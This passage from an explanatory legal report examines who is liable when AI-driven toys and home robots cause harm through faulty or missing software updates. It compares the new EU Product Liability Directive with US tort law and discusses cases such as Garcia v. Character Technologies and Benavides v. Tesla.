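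The wider definition does not solve the problem of proof. A transcript is enough to establish that a toy explains how to strike a match, and engineers can check whether a new version still does. There is no comparable test for how a toy's companionship affects a child's development. R.J. Cross of PIRG told Daily Voice that the long-term effects will remain unknown until the first children raised with such toys grow up. EU authorities can act sooner, because the General Product Safety Regulation allows for precaution when the science is unsettled, but a maker would have good grounds to contest a recall based on precaution alone.

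Choosing a remedy is also harder. Taking away an overheating toy makes a child safer, though perhaps briefly unhappy. If the danger is that a child has become too attached to a toy, switching it off suddenly may cause some of the distress the authority wants to prevent. As a gentler measure, based on Miko's option to disable open conversation, the maker could turn off the chatbot remotely, leave the stored stories and games working, and tell parents beforehand so they can prepare the child.

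## Who pays when an update, or a missing one, causes harm?

Safety regulators can make a company correct a product, but people the product has already hurt usually have to seek compensation under liability law. In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, will replace a 1985 directive on 9 December 2026. The old directive was written on the assumption that makers lose control of a product when they sell it. Under the new one, makers that can still update a device will be liable for harm from faulty updates, and sometimes for harm caused by not sending an update. American law is less predictable because it varies between states, and courts have not settled whether software is a product.

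### What makes a product defective

Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person does not have to show that the maker was careless. They must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. Software now counts as a product. According to the directive's recitals, this includes cloud software, and AI developers count as manufacturers. The rules therefore cover a talking toy's server-run model as well as its chip. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

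A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including how children behave, and how any ability to learn after sale affects the product. According to the recitals, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. If a home robot learned to push open a stair gate, its maker could not escape liability by showing that nobody had programmed it to.

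Courts must also take recalls into account, but a recall does not create a presumption that the product was defective. A court cannot find a product defective solely because the maker later released a better version. A patch can still support a claim, particularly if the maker's records show that the patch was meant to remove a danger.

It is unsettled whether a toy's spoken advice can make it defective, because the recitals say that information is not a product. In a 2021 case against the Austrian publisher KRONE-Verlag, the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that a column telling readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes did not make the newspaper a defective product. The maker of a bear that explains how to strike a match could rely on that ruling. But the bear's software generates the advice as it runs, and the recitals recognise that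 software can cause damage through its execution. A court would have good reason to find such a bear defective if it was sold for young children.

### What people can claim, and for how long

Compensation covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use for work. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The recitals describe this as damage that affects a person's general state of health and may require treatment, so a diagnosed anxiety disorder could qualify.

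The directive does not cover damage to the defective product itself. If an update permanently disabled a robot without harming anything else, the owner would need to claim under consumer contract law. Privacy breaches alone do not trigger liability under the directive.

An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who could be liable. The right to compensation also expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but an ordinary update does not. If a robot reached the market in January 2027 and received a faulty ordinary update in October 2036, anyone hurt would have about three months to start proceedings.

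### Why "the defect arose after sale" fails

Under the 1985 directive, a maker can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. This defence suits a maker whose update was faulty, because the robot worked safely until the update arrived.

The new directive keeps the defence except for defects caused by software, updates, a substantial modification or a related service, if these are within the maker's control. A related service is a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions, such as a voice assistant. The maker has control if it supplies an update, lets another company supply one, or is able to supply one.

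The defence also fails if the defect comes from a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". The recitals mention only security updates on this point, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a vision model that has become less accurate through drift. The wider reading seems better, because the article refers to safety without limiting it to security.

The directive does not require makers to provide updates, but it can make them pay for harm caused by a missing one. This liability can continue after the support period under the Cyber Resilience Act ends, because the maker may still be able to send updates. Liability is less clear once the maker has closed its update servers. The maker could argue that it no longer has control, and the injured person could reply that it gave up control by choice.

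Makers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. According to the recitals, that time covers the whole period in which the maker had control of the product, so if researchers discover a fault in the third year, the maker may lose this defence from then on. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it with an exception for genetic engineering.

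### Getting evidence from the maker

A family usually has no access to a robot's test results or version history. If they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court must require the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The maker may have to create new documents, such as a list of the models the robot used and their test results.

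The court must presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. According to the recitals, failing to equip a product with logging that the law requires counts as breaking such a rule. But the AI Act's logging duty for high-risk AI in products does not start until August 2028, so many makers can still keep few records without breaking it.

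Another presumption helps claimants when a product is complex. If they still face excessive difficulties in proving their case after disclosure, they need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The European Parliament and Council give machine learning as an example of such complexity and say that claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works. If a robot hit a toddler two days after an update, the parents could point to the timing and to similar reports from other owners. The maker could then rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that the old model also failed to detect the toddler in the same pictures.

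### The start date and the late states

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, but the old directive covered only products from before that date, so neither would have applied to a product placed on the market on 9 December. A correction published in May 2026 changed the date to 8 December.

Member states have to write the directive into national law. By about August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith. Twelve others had draft laws, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

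Sweden's parliament was due to vote on 25 November on a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). A robot first supplied there in mid-December could therefore fall within the directive before the national law is in force. As of 4 December, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Northern Ireland must also implement the directive by 9 December (CMS, *Transposition Time*).

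When a state is late in writing the directive into national law, injured people are in a weak position. Under general EU law, a directive does not by itself create duties for private companies, so an Austrian family could not sue a robot maker directly under this one. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the family might be able to claim damages from the state for the delay.

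### Two robots and one update

Suppose two families in Germany buy identical home robots, one on 1 November 2026 and the other on 1 February 2027. In March 2027, both robots receive a new vision model meant to keep them from stopping at stray socks, but the model also fails to detect toddlers sitting on the floor. In each home, the robot hits a child, causing €3,000 in costs, and breaks a €400 vase. The update also corrupts photographs stored on the robot, which cost €250 to recover.

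Which rules apply depends on when each unit was first supplied in the EU, which can be earlier than the date a family bought it. If an importer delivered the second robot to a shop in November and the shop sold it in February, the old rules would apply. The table assumes that the importer first supplied it in January.

| | Robot sold in November | Robot sold in February |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules | 1985 directive | New directive |
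| Can the maker say the defect arose after sale? | Yes, and it would probably win | No, because it controlled the update |
| Help with evidence | Depends on national law | Disclosure and the new presumptions |
| Injury, €3,000 | Only if the maker's defence fails | Yes |
| Vase, €400 | No, because the old €500 threshold excludes it | Yes |
| Photographs, €250 | No | Yes |
| Most the family can recover | €3,000 | €3,650 |

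The first family may get nothing under the 1985 directive, so the defence matters far more than the €650 difference in damages. They could still sue for negligence, since German courts have long required makers to monitor their products after sale. But they would have to prove fault, for example by showing that the maker had not tested the new model on pictures of children.

The family could also argue that the update is a new product in its own right, covered by the new directive because software is a product and the maker supplied this software in March 2027. But the old directive continues to apply to products already on the market, and that rule would have little effect on connected devices if every update were a new product.

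A better argument is that the update substantially modified the robot, because the recitals treat a substantially modified product as new from the date of the update. The new model made the robot more dangerous, so the argument would mainly depend on whether the maker had foreseen such a change in its initial risk assessment. If it had, the maker would be more likely to stay under the old rules.

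Even a substantial modification might not bring the robot under the directive, which applies to products "placed on the market" after 8 December. The directive defines this as first supply in the EU, and the robot was first supplied in November. The recitals favour the family, but the articles carry more legal weight. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

### Dividing the cost

The device maker is liable for defective components that it integrated into the product or allowed others to integrate. The injured person can also sue the component's manufacturer, including the provider of an AI model that made the device defective. Each company can owe the full amount, so the injured person does not have to work out which one was at fault.

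The companies can then divide the cost between themselves. No contract can reduce what the injured person receives, but the directive leaves claims between companies largely to national law. A toy maker could therefore pay a family in full and recover little from a model provider whose terms limit its liability.

A model provider can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the device's design or the maker's instructions. This defense could work if the provider had said its model was unsuitable for young children and a toy maker used it anyway. The defense would be weaker if the provider had replaced the model behind an auto-updated alias and the replacement gave more dangerous answers. The toy maker would still be liable to the family, because it had agreed to let the provider make such changes.

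If the maker is outside the EU, as many toy companies are, the importer or the maker's authorised representative is also liable. If there is neither, the company that stores and ships the product can be liable. If no responsible EU company can be identified, a shop can be liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. An online marketplace faces a similar rule if it leads buyers to think it is supplying the product itself.

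Suppose an owner refuses an update that would have stopped a robot from driving into people. If the robot then injures the owner, a court can reduce or refuse compensation because the owner was negligent. If it injures a visitor, the owner's refusal does not reduce the maker's liability for a defect the robot had when it was sold. But if the danger arose later and the maker offered a fix in time, the maker could probably still argue that the defect arose after sale, since it could not make the owner install the update.

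The owner's toddler may be in the same position as the visitor. The directive allows a reduction for the fault of the injured person or of anyone that person is responsible for, and a toddler is not responsible for a parent.

### American duties after sale

In the US, product liability is mostly state law. In a design-defect claim, the injured person typically argues that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, or that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Courts generally assess the design at the time of sale, so these claims are hard to apply when a later update introduced the fault. It may be easier to claim that the company wrote or tested the update negligently.

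The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary that does not bind courts, recognises a duty to warn after sale. It applies when a reasonable seller would give a warning, which depends on four conditions:

- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk
- it can identify users who are probably unaware of the risk
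- it can reach them with a warning they can act on
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them

The maker of a connected robot can usually send a message to every owner's phone, whereas a ladder maker often cannot identify its customers. This makes a duty to warn customers after sale much easier to establish for connected devices, in states that recognise such a duty.

The duty to recall is much weaker. Under the *Restatement*, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically required the recall, or if the seller started one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. A company that could repair every robot overnight might therefore meet its post-sale duties just by sending a warning. This limit made more sense when a recall meant collecting goods from people's homes. American courts have not settled whether cheap remote repairs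 should change it.

### Is software a product in the United States?

The *Restatement* defines products mainly as tangible goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to a mushroom guide after two readers relied on it and ate poisonous mushrooms. A robot or toy bear is clearly a product, but a maker could cite this case to argue that what the bear says is not.

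In the Florida case *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot app, died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed product liability claims to proceed over defects in the app's design, as opposed to the ideas it expressed. She also allowed a claim against Google as an alleged supplier of a component, which could matter for companies that supply AI models for other companies' products. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

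Under that distinction, a family could probably sue over a toy bear whose safety filter stops working in long conversations. A claim based only on what the bear said about matches would be less certain.

Congress could settle the question. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some claims when professionals use their systems, so it would do little for toy makers. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

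In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposal for separate AI liability rules that would have made it easier to sue for negligence. EU lawmakers are divided over whether to revive such rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The Benavides verdict

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an American jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between the carmaker and a careless driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

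In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury awarded $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter (Electrek, 2026). Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025).

If $43 million is 33% of the victims' losses, the total was about $130 million. Under the EU directive, McGee's carelessness would not have reduced what the victims could claim from Tesla, because he was a third party. Tesla could have been liable for all their losses and then tried to recover McGee's share from him. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European courts generally award much less for similar injuries.

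In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. According to *Benavides v. Tesla*, an article on a car complaints website, Tesla had objected to evidence about other crashes and argued that one driver's recklessness did not show that the company had disregarded human life. The case is now before a federal appeals court.

In July 2026, a coalition of business groups told that court the verdict would wrongly impose a duty to adopt non-standard car features (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the award or cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The cap would cut the total from $243 million to about $172 million.

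The case did not depend on a faulty or missing update. But if the appeals court accepts that Tesla should have built in stronger safeguards, later claimants could argue that carmakers should also send such safeguards to cars already on the road. Tesla tightened Autopilot's driver monitoring in its 2023 recall. US federal courts generally protect companies that improve a product after an accident by not letting plaintiffs use the improvement to prove that the earlier version was defective.

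Further rulings may be slow to come. In September 2026, Tesla settled a case over a fatal Autopilot crash into a fire engine, having settled another in June over a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Settlements can compensate families, but they don't establish what the law requires of other makers.

### Does liability discourage updates?

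The three attorneys general argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. A similar argument applies to updates, because a company that changes a working device risks being sued over the change. Whether that risk discourages the company from updating the device depends on what it would owe if it did nothing.

Suppose a fault in 100,000 home robots injures ten people a year, and each injury costs €20,000. An update would cost the maker €50,000, prevent eight of those injuries, but cause one new injury. The table shows the maker's costs over a year.

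| What the maker pays for | Without the update | With the update |
|---|---|---|
| All injuries | €200,000 | €110,000 |
| Only injuries caused by the update | €0 | €70,000 |
| All injuries, but only one victim in four claims | €50,000 | €65,000 |

If the maker pays for all injuries, it saves €90,000 by updating. It has a financial reason not to update if it pays only for new injuries, or if few victims claim. Making claims easier, as the EU directive does, could therefore encourage updates. The figures are invented, and a real maker would also consider its reputation and insurance.

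A company that designed a device it could not update, to avoid the EU rules, would still be liable for defects present at sale, such as a model that never recognised toddlers reliably. The Cyber Resilience Act will also require makers to deal with security flaws, and a court could presume that a device is defective if its maker breaks that requirement.

But the directive leaves some advantage to makers of devices that cannot be updated. If a robot became dangerous only because of changes after sale, such as new furniture that its vision model could not recognise, a maker with no control over the software could argue that the defect arose after sale. A court could limit this advantage by deciding that the public is entitled to expect such a robot to be updatable.

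American law gives companies more mixed incentives. A company can still be sued over the original design if it does nothing, and it may have to warn owners once it knows, or should know, of a serious risk. But a careless voluntary recall can create new liability. This gives a cautious company a reason to send a warning and leave the software alone, even when a repair would protect people better.

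Staged rollouts create a related problem. If a maker sends a safety fix to 1% of its robots and one without it injures somebody the next day, the victim can point out that the maker already had a fix. The US rule on later improvements would not exclude that evidence, because the fix came before the injury. The maker's best defence would be records showing that it was checking the fix for new dangers and had told the other owners to keep their robots switched off until they received it.
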